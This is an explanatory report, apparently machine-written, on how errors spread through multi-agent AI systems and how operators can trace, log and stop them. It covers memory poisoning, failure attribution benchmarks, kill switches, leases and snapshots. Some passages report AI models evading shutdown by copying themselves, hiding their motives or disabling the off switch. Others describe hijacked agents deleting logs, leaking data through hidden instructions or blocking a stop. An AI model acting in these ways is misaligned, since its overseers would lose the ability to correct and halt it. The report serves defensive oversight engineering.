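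An agent's vulnerability to bad memory entries also depends on how its software loads memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so a bad entry is always present. OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the agent requests it, was much less vulnerable.

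Summaries make a bad entry harder to find. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for contamination that survives when an agent summarizes its history. For instance, a summary might shorten the support agent's note to "at-risk account" and drop the closing date that would have shown where the mistake came from.

### Many agents acting on one fault

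A fault in input that all the agents share does more damage than a fault in one agent's input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted false facts in question-answering tasks for six kinds of agent team, using three models. Accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the false fact was in the shared input, and by about 2–4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21–33 points from a shared fault.

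Agents can also spread faults to each other. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in each of six systems an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the systems, including some with an agent assigned to review the work, every agent came to rely on the notice.

Xie and colleagues model this as a contagion. In each round of messages, an agent adopts the error from a neighbour that holds it with probability β, and drops the error with probability δ. If each of n agents reads messages from all the others, an error that starts small tends to spread when:

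(n − 1) × β > δ

For teams in which all agents talk to each other, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, which would put even two agents over the threshold. Removing a few agents would therefore slow the spread, but stopping it would also require better correction. The general version of this test can be misleading because it predicts no lasting growth in a chain that never loops back, even though an error can still travel from one end of the chain to the other.

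How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two systems where a supervisor directs several workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the infection rates were 9.7% and 15.9%.

### Error amplification in different teams

A supervisor that checks its workers' output can contain their errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with benchmarks that included financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game. Single agents and teams had the same tools and the same limit on the total text they could generate.

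| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the trace | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, answers joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Agents debating with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text in the traces. It doesn't mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error amplification by itself also didn't significantly predict success once they accounted for the other differences between teams.

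The coordinator caught some errors. Agents left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 15.8–25.2% for a single agent. But the team took almost four times as many turns and completed about the same share of tasks. The benefit depended heavily on the task. Coordinated teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50.3% worse at the planning game, where each step depends on the last.

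### Loops between agents that each behave correctly

Suppose the reporting agent rates Northgate Foods as a low-value customer because the company appears to be leaving. The support agent gives low-value customers slower service. Northgate Foods disputes its exit fee, gets no answer and withholds payment. The billing agent marks it as a credit risk, and the reporting agent lowers its rating again.

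Each agent follows a sensible rule. Correcting the closing date no longer fixes the problem, because the payments really are late and the data now support the bad rating.

In a simple model, each trip round such a loop multiplies a distortion by g, and the loop becomes dangerous when g is greater than 1. After k trips, the distortion is gᵏ times its original size. With g = 0.7, a $1,000 error in a customer's estimated value shrinks to about $28 after ten trips, but with g = 1.3 it grows to about $13,800. People who review accounts once a month would take ten months to complete ten trips and might notice the error on the way, whereas agents that react to every change could complete them in minutes.

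SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a database slows down and one agent adds capacity. A second agent sees unused capacity and removes some, while a third sends more traffic to the database, which fails within two minutes. Its author is an executive at Cisco, which sells monitoring products, but the article also cites real outages that did not involve AI agents. In a 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services, an automated system that was running late replaced a newer network configuration with an older one while another system was cleaning up. Both systems were working as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that testing each component can't replace checks on the whole system.

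### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained such failures in general terms in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that some systems are bound to have accidents because they combine two properties. Interactive complexity means parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means one event quickly leads to the next, leaving operators little room to step in.

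Agent systems can combine hidden connections with tight coupling. The billing and support agents look like separate services, but they share a customer record, a memory store and perhaps the same model. Since agents choose their tools as they work, some of the connections between them won't appear on any diagram. The coupling is tight if the billing agent sends an invoice seconds after a record changes. Knight Capital's technicians faced the same combination in 2012, and their attempted fix made the losses worse.

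Failures can spread whether control is centralised or not. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises Perrow's dilemma: decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it tightens the coupling but reduces complexity. The experiments with supervisors fit this pattern, since a supervisor catches workers' errors but passes its own to everyone.

Some large failures are not normal accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow blamed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl on serious failures of management. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that applying the theory to a particular AI system requires identifying the interactions involved. The exit fee sent to Northgate Foods is an ordinary failure by that standard, since one missing check explains it. The loop described next is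 closer to a normal accident.

The main objection to Perrow is that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied how these high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, do it. These organisations look for small signs of trouble, let the person who knows most make the decision, and have several people check the same thing. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies this research to AI, and Cemri and colleagues connect it to MAST. For example, an agent that guesses instead of asking fails to defer to someone who knows more.

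Redundancy adds little when two checks miss the same errors, as auto mode and the human testers often did in Anthropic's experiment. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect layers of defence to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. That is hard to achieve with agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct each other.

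Still, Perrow's conclusion is probably too pessimistic for much office software, which is easier to pause than a nuclear reaction. A company can hold an invoice for an hour, for example. Agents are often tightly coupled only because someone chose to make the process faster instead of leaving slack between steps.

### Checks at hand-offs

The check that takes the least computation at a hand-off is an ordinary program, which adds little delay because it doesn't call a model. *Maat* (2026) describes such checks, including whether required fields are present and whether names stay the same from one agent to the next. But a check for consistent names would miss the "Northgate Foods" error, because the name stays the same at every hand-off after the first mistake. To catch it, the program would have to compare the record with the original email, for example by looking up the sender's address.

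Checking the meaning of a message takes longer. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that agree, returns those that conflict, and handles the rest according to one of three settings. The table gives averages from tests in which someone had planted a false claim.

| Setting | What happens to uncertain claims | Results free of the false claim | Time per usable result |
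|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Passed on with a warning | 89% | 150 s |
| Balanced | Checked if they come from an influential agent | 93% | 180 s |
| Strict | All checked | 94% | 218 s |

In a related test without the filter, runs took about 41 seconds and only 2% avoided the false claim. The filter's fastest setting provided most of the benefit but more than tripled the run time. The strictest setting took 68 seconds longer than the fastest and raised the share of runs that avoided the false claim by five percentage points.

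A few well-placed checks can be enough to improve results. Cemri and colleagues improved task success by 15.6% in one system by adding a step that checked the result against the overall goal. Yu and colleagues used a model of how errors spread to choose a single agent, then gave that agent retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more text than no retrieval. Giving evidence to every agent used far more text and was not always more accurate.

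### Separate memory and limits on fan-out

If each task starts with an empty memory, the support agent's note can't affect next month's work. ElBendary's design for screening CVs uses this rule. But the agent then has to find everything out again for each task. If that takes 20 seconds and the company runs 500 tasks, it adds about 2.8 hours of agent time a day, although many tasks can run at once.

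A less drastic method is to divide the memory by customer or user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which an agent returned one user's data to another. Separate stores prevented this, as did checking who owned each entry. But neither measure would block a wrong note about Northgate Foods, because the note would be in the right customer's store. For shared memory, *Always-On Agents* also recommends that saving an entry never make it available to more agents or purposes than before. Under this rule, the support agent's note couldn't reach billing.

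Fan-out is the number of agents or actions that one output can trigger. Suppose 30 agents use the customer records. The company could release a bulk update to one agent, then to five, then to all 30, with ten minutes of checks between stages. The last agents would get the update 20 minutes late, but a fault found at the first stage would have reached only one agent. Rate limits can also slow the spread.

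Smaller teams may even save time. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though these are extrapolations from smaller teams.

Engineers can also limit feedback loops by letting only one agent change each setting, or by making agents wait before reacting to each other's changes. A ten-minute wait would stop the database agents from reversing each other every few seconds, but it would also delay their response to a real surge in traffic.

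### Quarantine for data that an agent wrote

With quarantine, anything an agent writes stays unconfirmed until it passes a check, and other agents keep using the last confirmed version. The closing date for Northgate Foods would wait in a queue while billing and support treated the account as open.

Another test by Xie and colleagues shows that finding an error achieves little if other agents can still use it. When they left the filter's checks on but removed its power to block or return claims, only 3% of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no filter. Runs with this weakened filter also took twice as long as undefended ones.

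The delay depends on how many changes a program can confirm by itself. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and a program confirms 95% of them within seconds, 50 remain for a person. At two minutes each, they take 100 minutes a day. An account closure can usually wait until the afternoon, but a stolen card needs to be blocked at once, so the company might let the agent block cards immediately and quarantine only the changes that are hard to reverse.

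Quarantine works best early. Xie and colleagues corrected an error at different points in a run and counted the rounds of work it had already contaminated. The average was 1.0 rounds when they corrected it at the second step and 3.9 when they corrected it at the sixth. By then the company also has to quarantine whatever other agents derived from the bad record, including the invoice, the support note and the sales report. It can find these only if it has recorded what each agent read and wrote.

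## Tracing a failure back to its cause

Northgate Foods complains about an exit fee it should never have been charged. The company that charged the fee now has to find out where the wrong closing date came from and what else its agents did because of it. Both tasks depend on records its software made before anyone knew there was a problem.

### What to record

A trace consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a database update. Each span carries three identifiers: the trace's, its own and that of its parent, the operation that triggered it. An investigator can follow the parent identifiers backwards from the invoice to the email that started the process, or forwards from the email to all its consequences.

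The links remain intact only if each service passes the identifiers to the next. When one service calls another over the web, it can send them in a header, using a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium. If a support agent instead saves a note that a new run reads a month later, the software must store the identifiers with the note, and the new run must record a link to the old trace.

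OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, includes conventions for AI agents. These standardize the names of operations, such as invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool, and of details such as the agent's identifier and the conversation. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as under development, so the names could change. By default, the conventions leave out the text the model reads and writes, because it may contain private data.

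Leaving out that text makes diagnosis much harder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failed runs whose logs contained only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. For their own collection of 220 failures, they recorded each agent's instructions, full input, output, and tool calls with results, along with the system's design. An AI investigator found the right step in 30% of these failures when it had the full records, and in 17% when it had only the outputs. In the Northgate case, the recorded input would show whether the intake agent saw both customers and guessed, or whether its search returned only one.

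### Eight events and a lost link

Timestamps can put events in the wrong order because clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that needs no shared clock. Event a happened before event b if:

- both occurred in the same process and a came first,
- a was the sending of a message and b was its receipt, or
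- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

Counters can track this order. Each process adds one to its counter for every event and attaches the count to every message it sends. When a process receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own count and the message's.

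The table shows a trace of the Northgate failure. When the intake agent changes a customer record, the software sends a message to the billing and support agents.

| Event | Agent | What it did | Parent | Clock | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Intake | Received an email signed "Northgate" | None | 10:00:00 | 1 |
| B | Intake | Searched the records and found two customers | A | 10:00:04 | 2 |
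| C | Intake | Entered a closing date for Northgate Foods | B | 10:00:09 | 3 |
| D | Billing | Read the changed record | C | 09:58:12 | 4 |
| E | Billing | Sent Northgate Foods an exit fee | D | 09:58:20 | 5 |
| F | Support | Read the changed record | C | 10:00:15 | 4 |
| G | Support | Saved a note that the customer was leaving | F | 10:00:18 | 5 |
| H | Support | Refused a request from Northgate Foods | F | 10:07:30 | 6 |

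The counters show that the intake agent entered the closing date (C, at 3) before the billing agent read it (D, at 4). The billing agent's clock is two minutes slow, so the clock times put the reading first, which would seem to rule out the intake agent as the cause.

A lower count doesn't prove that an event influenced one with a higher count. The invoice (E) has a lower count than the refusal (H), but the two are concurrent. Even an event that did happen before another is only a possible cause. The note (G) came before the refusal in the same agent, but an investigator would still have to check whether the agent had used it.

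Now suppose the message to the billing agent loses its header. D no longer has a parent, so D and E look like a separate task. The trace can no longer answer these questions:

- Who entered the closing date that led to the fee? The billing agent's part of the trace starts with a record that already contains it.
- What did the email set off? A search forwards from A finds the note and the refusal but misses the invoice, so the company might correct the record and still collect the fee.
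- Did the billing agent act before or after the intake agent's change? Only the clocks are left, and they give the wrong answer.

The trace still shows how the intake agent chose the customer and why the support agent refused to help. An investigator could guess the missing link from the customer's name and the approximate times, unless several agents had changed the same record that morning.

### The decisive error

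Researchers call the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success the decisive error. If correcting step t and redoing everything after it produces a new run, then:

t* = the smallest t for which the new run succeeds

In the Northgate trace, the decisive error is C, although the failure only became visible at the invoice. The search at B worked, and if the intake agent had chosen the other customer or asked the sender, none of the later harm would have followed.

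Chen and colleagues use a different rule when a later agent has the job of catching mistakes. If the billing agent were responsible for checking closing dates against the original email, they would place the decisive error at D, because until then the company could still have avoided the failure. The choice of rule affects whether engineers repair the intake agent or the check. Two sets of test data can also list different "correct" answers for the same run because they use different rules.

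A single decisive step may not exist if several steps each made failure more likely. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead measure the agent's chance of success after each step, V, and how far each step lowers it:

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose the chance of success is 70% at the start, 60% after an ambiguous search, 10% after a wrong guess and zero at the end. The guess accounts for 50 of the 70 points lost, or 71% of the responsibility.

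### Why replay is expensive

To test whether a particular step caused the failure, an engineer has to restart the agent from its state at that step, correct the step and see whether the task now succeeds. A model's output can vary between runs, so one rerun proves little. If the agent would have succeeded half the time from that point without the correction, a success after it could easily be luck.

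Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 reruns to trace how the chance of success changed over one failed run. At five minutes each, those reruns would take about 28 hours of agent time. The tasks were repairs to public software, which are well suited to reruns because automatic tests can judge the result.

Replaying a run also requires the same environment as the original. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands in fresh containers without network access, and rejected any run whose results differed from the originals. They could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the other 24 printed values that changed each time.

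A live business is harder to reconstruct. The company would have to restore the customer database as it was that morning and replace its email and payment services with recorded responses, so that a rerun didn't send a second invoice. The recordings stop being useful as soon as the corrected agent does something new, such as asking the sender which Northgate they mean, because no recording contains the answer.

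*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures whose causes are already known. Its software exactly replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs for testing tools that trace failures automatically, though inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

### How well models find the cause

Reading a trace takes much less computation than replaying it, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the decisive error from the text alone. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, was published in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs with causes labelled by people. In the original tests, whose results are now outdated, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in 14.2%.

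*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used simple prompts with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Two newer systems do more than prompt a model. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then has a model follow suspicious steps to their effects. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal signals.

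| Test on Who&When | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, simple prompts | Short (9 steps on average) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, simple prompts | Long (29 steps on average) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues | All | 69–72% | 49–53% |
| Jin and colleagues | Short | Not reported | 45% |
| Jin and colleagues | Long | Not reported | 33% |

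The rows cover different selections of runs, so small differences between rows mean little. Zheng and colleagues' scores for long runs differ by multiples of 3.57 points, which implies only 28 runs.

Long traces remain difficult for Deng and colleagues' system, which found the exact step of the error in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Its best version came within three steps of the labelled error in about 72% of all runs, so it is more useful for narrowing the search. Its results also support recording the links between steps. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when the researchers removed the links that show how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps. The system has to infer many of these links from text, but a good trace could supply them directly.

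Scores are much higher on planted errors. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on a selection from *Who&When Pro*, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% after training on other runs from that benchmark. These scores probably overstate how well the systems would do on natural failures. With the same model, a simple prompt that Deng and colleagues used for comparison found 69.7% of the planted errors but only 17.9% of the errors in Who&When.

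Another benchmark, *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), contains 693 runs, 443 of which ended in a plausible but false answer. With an ordinary prompt, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step that caused the error in 41.1% of those 443. GPT-5 found it in 32.7% with an ordinary prompt and in 42.7% when it read the run one step at a time, but the second method processed more than three times as much text.

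Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The paper's headline figure for these errors, 11.6%, is an average across five commercial models, the best of which, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 19.4%. These figures come from 2025 models and are now outdated. They are also not a fair estimate for ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four AI judges agreed.

### Whether the labels mark the cause

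These scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels may be wrong. Liu and colleagues' annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases. Shen and colleagues tested such judgements by restarting the agent and measuring its chance of success. Four AI judges marked 162 steps as the first mistake, but the measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of them. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, as the chance did not fall at five of the ten steps tested.

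The newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. The agent may really have made some of those mistakes and fixed them later, but an investigator who doesn't know the run succeeded could waste time on them.

The restarts have weaknesses too. Shen and colleagues tested most of the marked steps with 16 reruns on each side, which can miss a small drop, and they confirmed the exact position of the largest drop in only 13 of the 47 runs. Still, they estimate that restarting failing runs at the point the measurements indicated would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a judge's chosen step would slightly lower it. A company should therefore treat a model's answer as a place to start looking, and use replay where it needs to be sure.

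### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can destroy the evidence. A hijacked agent might delete entries, and a well-behaved one might remove log files while freeing disk space. The model's own account can't replace the log, because it may be mistaken. Unreliable records also complicated the reconstruction of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The harness, the network proxy or the service receiving a request should write the log instead, and send it to a machine where the agent has no permission to change it.

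A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, contents of entry i)

In a hash-chained log, changing one entry changes its hash and every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a company also needs to send the latest hash regularly to a separate system. Digital signatures can show who wrote an entry. Sohail and Haider describe the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy and produces a signed record of the decision.

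An intact log can look normal even after a failure. Anthropic warns that after hidden instructions have led an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". In the Cowork attack, only the account was wrong, so a log that recorded just the destination and the result would have looked normal. The intake agent's change to Northgate Foods would also look normal, as would the two changes to the wrong record that the application accepted in Sohail and Haider's test.

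Anthropic concludes that there is no signal to find afterwards, which is true if the log lists only the agent's calls. If the log also contains what the agent read, an investigator can find the hidden instructions or compare the email with the customer record. But someone has to suspect a problem first. Any AI model that helps with the search will also read the hidden instructions, so it should have no tools that an attacker could use.

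### Linking records between companies

A company's trace usually stops at another company's systems. Suppose Northgate Foods has its own agent, which pays the exit fee automatically. Each company then has half the record, and matching the halves by time and amount becomes unreliable when agents send thousands of payments.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, along with information that others can look up. They point out that without one, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, or whom to ask to shut down a faulty system. In our example, the billing agent would attach its identifier to the invoice, and Northgate Foods would store it with the payment. The first company could then look up the identifier in its own log and find event E.

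An identifier that anyone can copy is poor evidence, so the agent's operator would need to sign it. Even a signed identifier shows only which agent sent the invoice, and investigators would still need the internal trace to find out why. A permanent identifier would also let outsiders follow one customer's agent across many services. The operator could reduce this risk by issuing a new identifier for each task and disclosing whose agent it was only after an incident. Operators with something to hide may not cooperate, though a service could refuse risky requests from agents without an identifier.

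### Storage, privacy and delay

Full traces can become very large because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each of n steps adds s tokens, saving the full input every time stores:

s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving everything the model saw at every step takes about 20 million tokens, or roughly 80 MB at four bytes per token. Saving each new piece of text once, with a list of the pieces the model saw at each step, takes about 0.8 MB. At 10,000 tasks a day, that reduces storage from 800 GB to 8 GB. The software must also save any summary that replaces earlier text, or investigators won't know what the model read.

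Companies often save space by keeping only a sample of their traces. If they keep a random 1%, they have a 99% chance of losing the one they need. It would be better to keep every trace in which an agent changed a customer's record or sent something outside the company. Selecting traces by error message would have missed the Northgate trace, because no operation in it reported an error.

The text in a trace helps explain a failure, but it may contain customers' emails, medical details or passwords, and storing it creates another copy that could be stolen. The company can store the text separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, and keep only its hash in the main log. But if it deletes the text after 30 days, it can't explain a harmful note that another agent reads on day 40.

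Writing a log adds little delay if the agent doesn't wait for it. But a crash can then lose the last few entries, which may be the most important. For irreversible actions, the harness can wait until the log service confirms it has saved the request. At 10 milliseconds each, 200 confirmations take only two seconds, but the agent has to stop if the log service fails.

Inspecting every result before the agent reads it slows the task. If a small model takes half a second to inspect each result, 200 results add 100 seconds. Anthropic accepts some delay because inspection can stop an attack before any data leaves, whereas a log can only help explain the attack later.

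## Stopping an agent and everything it has started

A trace shows which agents and jobs a faulty agent has started, and an engineer needs that list to stop them all. Suppose a billing agent is sending wrong invoices. Pressing "stop" ends the model's loop, but more invoices may go out because the agent has already started a script, filled a queue and scheduled a job for the next morning.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

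Stopping an agent completely takes several operations. The times below are rough figures for ordinary cloud software, and a company would have to measure its own.

| Operation | How fast it acts | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| End the model's loop | Seconds, once the current step ends | Scripts and jobs the agent has already started |
| Kill its processes | Under a second on one machine | Jobs on other machines, requests already sent |
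| Revoke its credentials | At once if services check every request, otherwise when the token expires | Work that services have already accepted, other credentials |
| Cut its network access | Seconds | Programs inside the sandbox, jobs running elsewhere |
| Empty its queues | Seconds | Jobs that another program has already picked up |
| Cancel its scheduled jobs | Seconds for each job someone knows about | Jobs nobody has found |
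| Reach agents started elsewhere | Minutes to days, depending on who runs them | Anything their operator can't find or won't stop |

Revoking a credential can be much slower than it looks. Many services accept a signed token without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, because the check would slow every request. If a revoked token has 15 minutes left before it expires and the agent uses it ten times a second, the agent can take 15 × 60 × 10 = 9,000 more actions.

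The order of the steps also matters. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any process that dies, so an engineer has to turn off the supervisor before killing the agent. Emptying a queue achieves little while the agent is still filling it. Blocking outgoing traffic first usually limits the harm fastest, as long as the engineer's connection and the log stay open.

A tianpan.co blog post about slow kill switches sorts kill switches by speed. A switch held in the running program's memory can act within milliseconds to a few seconds if the server pushes the change out. A central setting takes seconds to a minute, and releasing new software without the agent takes minutes to tens of minutes. The post advises using the cheapest switch that is still faster than the damage, and suggests writing down when to move from one switch to a slower but more thorough one.

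None of these operations should need the agent's cooperation. A message telling the model to stop is just more text, and the model might finish its task before stopping. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to avoid a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the off switch. The switch therefore belongs in software that the agent can't change. This is difficult when the agent administers servers, because its credentials may also give it control of the switch. Keeping the switch in a separate account avoids that.

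### One agent that becomes 156

Suppose an agent starts five others, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more. The delegation tree then contains:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents

Killing the original agent leaves 155 orphans, which are agents that keep running after the agent that started them has ended. Orphans need not be malicious, and an ordinary crash can also leave them.

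A central register is more reliable than passing the stop order down the tree, because if one of the first five agents fails to pass the order on, that agent and the 30 below it keep running. Each agent's harness records every new agent and its parent in the register, so a program can stop all of them directly. The register must first block any new agents in that tree, or those still running could start replacements.

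Registration also has to be a condition of getting credentials or computing time. If it were a separate step that worked 99% of the time, the chance that all 155 orphans were registered would be 0.99¹⁵⁵, or about 21%.

Tomašev and colleagues include such tracking in what they call interruptibility. Authorised overseers should be able to stop a single action or a whole agent, and the system should keep track of every sub-process the agent has started or delegated. Automated safety systems may need the same power because people react too slowly. If a stop turns out to be unwarranted, there should be a safe way to resume the work.

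One proposal is a shared sandbox in which every agent, including those created by other agents, has a registered identity linked to a legal owner. It doesn't specify who counts as an authorised overseer, how quickly a stop must work, or how to track work that passes outside the sandbox. If a billing agent hands a job to another company's agent, the billing agent's operator may have no way to stop the second agent except by asking the other company to do it.

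### Permission that runs out

An agent with a lease may act only for a short time unless a server renews its permission. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for keeping copies of files consistent across a network. Short leases limited the effect of a machine that crashed or lost contact, because its rights soon expired.

Suppose all 156 agents have 30-second leases, which their harnesses renew every ten seconds. When an engineer stops the tree, the lease server refuses further renewals. Every orphan loses its permission within 30 seconds, even if nobody knows where it is running. If each orphan takes ten actions a second, the most they can do in that time is:

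155 agents × 10 actions a second × 30 seconds = 46,500 actions

A five-second lease would cut this to 7,750. A large tree can do a lot of harm even with a short lease, so the company still needs a shared limit on actions.

The agents should renew their leases with a central server, not with their parents. If each parent renewed its children's leases, an agent on the first level could run for 30 seconds after the original agent stopped and renew its children's leases just before its own expired. Those children could run until 60 seconds after the stop, and the 125 agents at the bottom until 90 seconds.

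Renewals usually create little traffic. RAMCloud's *Distributed Leases*, a design note for a data storage system, considers 100,000 servers that each renew twice a second. Their renewals would use at least 20% of the capacity of a coordinator that handles a million requests a second. If 100,000 agents each renewed every ten seconds, they would use about 1%.

The larger drawback is that legitimate work also stops if the lease server fails. With renewals every ten seconds, each agent has at least 20 seconds left on its lease when the server fails, so a shorter outage does no harm. A five-minute outage would stop every agent for about four and a half minutes. In RAMCloud, too, a server that can't renew its lease must stop handling requests until it reaches the coordinator again.

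A company could run several copies of the lease server, or let agents whose leases have expired continue with reversible work inside the sandbox. Letting these agents carry on as normal would avoid the interruption, but then an expired lease would not stop an agent that blocked the lease server.

The agent's own machine also can't be the only place that checks the lease. The method in *Leases* relies on clocks that agree closely, and a program that freezes for a minute may finish an action after its lease has expired. If the service that receives the action checks the lease, a slow clock on the agent's machine or a hijacked harness can't extend it. A credential that expires after 30 seconds works this way, though it can't stop a program that needs no credential.

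### Why pausing is harder than killing

Killing 156 agents may throw away hours of good work, so an engineer who isn't sure anything is wrong might prefer to pause them. But the agents can resume correctly only if their saved states are consistent with one another, and messages may be travelling between machines while the software saves those states.

Suppose two agents share an allowance of 20 refunds. Agent A holds 12 and agent B holds 8, and A transfers 5 to B. If the software saves A's state after A sends the 5 and B's state before they arrive, the saved total is 7 + 8 = 15, and five refunds are missing. If it saves A's state before the transfer and B's state after, the total is 12 + 13 = 25, and the agents could later issue five too many refunds.

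Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) solved this problem with special messages called markers. Kshemkalyani and Singhal's *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (2008) sets out the rules. Any process can start a snapshot by recording its own state and sending a marker on every outgoing connection. A process that receives its first marker does the same, and records the connection that delivered the marker as empty. For each other incoming connection, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before the marker. The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on all its incoming connections. The method requires each connection to deliver messages in the order they were sent.

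In the refund example, the procedure could run like this:

1. B records that it holds 8 refunds and sends a marker to A.
2. A has just sent the 5 when the marker arrives. It records that it holds 7, records the connection from B as empty and sends a marker back.
3. The 5 reach B ahead of A's marker. B has already saved its own state, so it records them as in transit.
4. A's marker reaches B, and the snapshot is complete.

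The recorded total is 7 + 8 + 5 = 20. Agent Communications Vault's *Distributed Snapshots* explains that the system could have passed through the recorded state but may never have been in it.

The procedure records a system's state without halting it. To pause the agents, the software would also have to hold each one where it recorded its state and store any later messages until it resumes. One agent in the middle of a ten-minute command could delay the whole pause by ten minutes. Card companies, couriers and customers don't send markers and won't wait. A hijacked agent that controls its own harness could prevent the snapshot from finishing by withholding its marker. Killing a process requires no reply from it, so killing is the better choice in an emergency.

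Snapshots can still help confirm that a stop has worked. They reliably detect conditions that stay true once they become true, such as every process having finished. If a snapshot shows no agent running and no request to start one in transit, the tree has ended, at least on the machines included in the snapshot.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

People can use more information about the circumstances than a program can, but they take minutes to react. An automatic stop can act in milliseconds, for example when an agent exceeds a limit on actions, errors or spending. But it can also mistakenly stop an agent that is working properly.

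Suppose a program checks 200 agents once a minute, and 0.01% of its checks give a false alarm. It makes 288,000 checks a day and stops about 29 healthy agents. If each waits 15 minutes for someone to restart it, the company loses about seven hours of agent time. Requiring two alarms in a row would prevent many of these mistaken stops, but it would also add a minute to every real stop. For the agent that corrupts ten $2 accounts a second, that minute costs $1,200.

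Whether to stop first and investigate later depends on what each mistake costs. If a needless stop costs C, and letting a faulty agent run during the investigation costs H, then stopping first is better when the probability of a real fault is greater than:

C / (C + H)

The account-corrupting agent does $6,000 of damage during a five-minute investigation. If a needless stop costs $500, stopping the agent before investigating makes sense when the chance of a real fault is above about 8%. If a needless stop would close a payment service and cost $50,000, the threshold rises to 89%. For a weaker alarm about that service, a company might slow the service down instead.

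Software circuit breakers, named after the electrical kind, are a common form of automatic stop. They have three states:

- Closed: requests pass through while the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, the breaker refuses every request for a set time, such as a minute.
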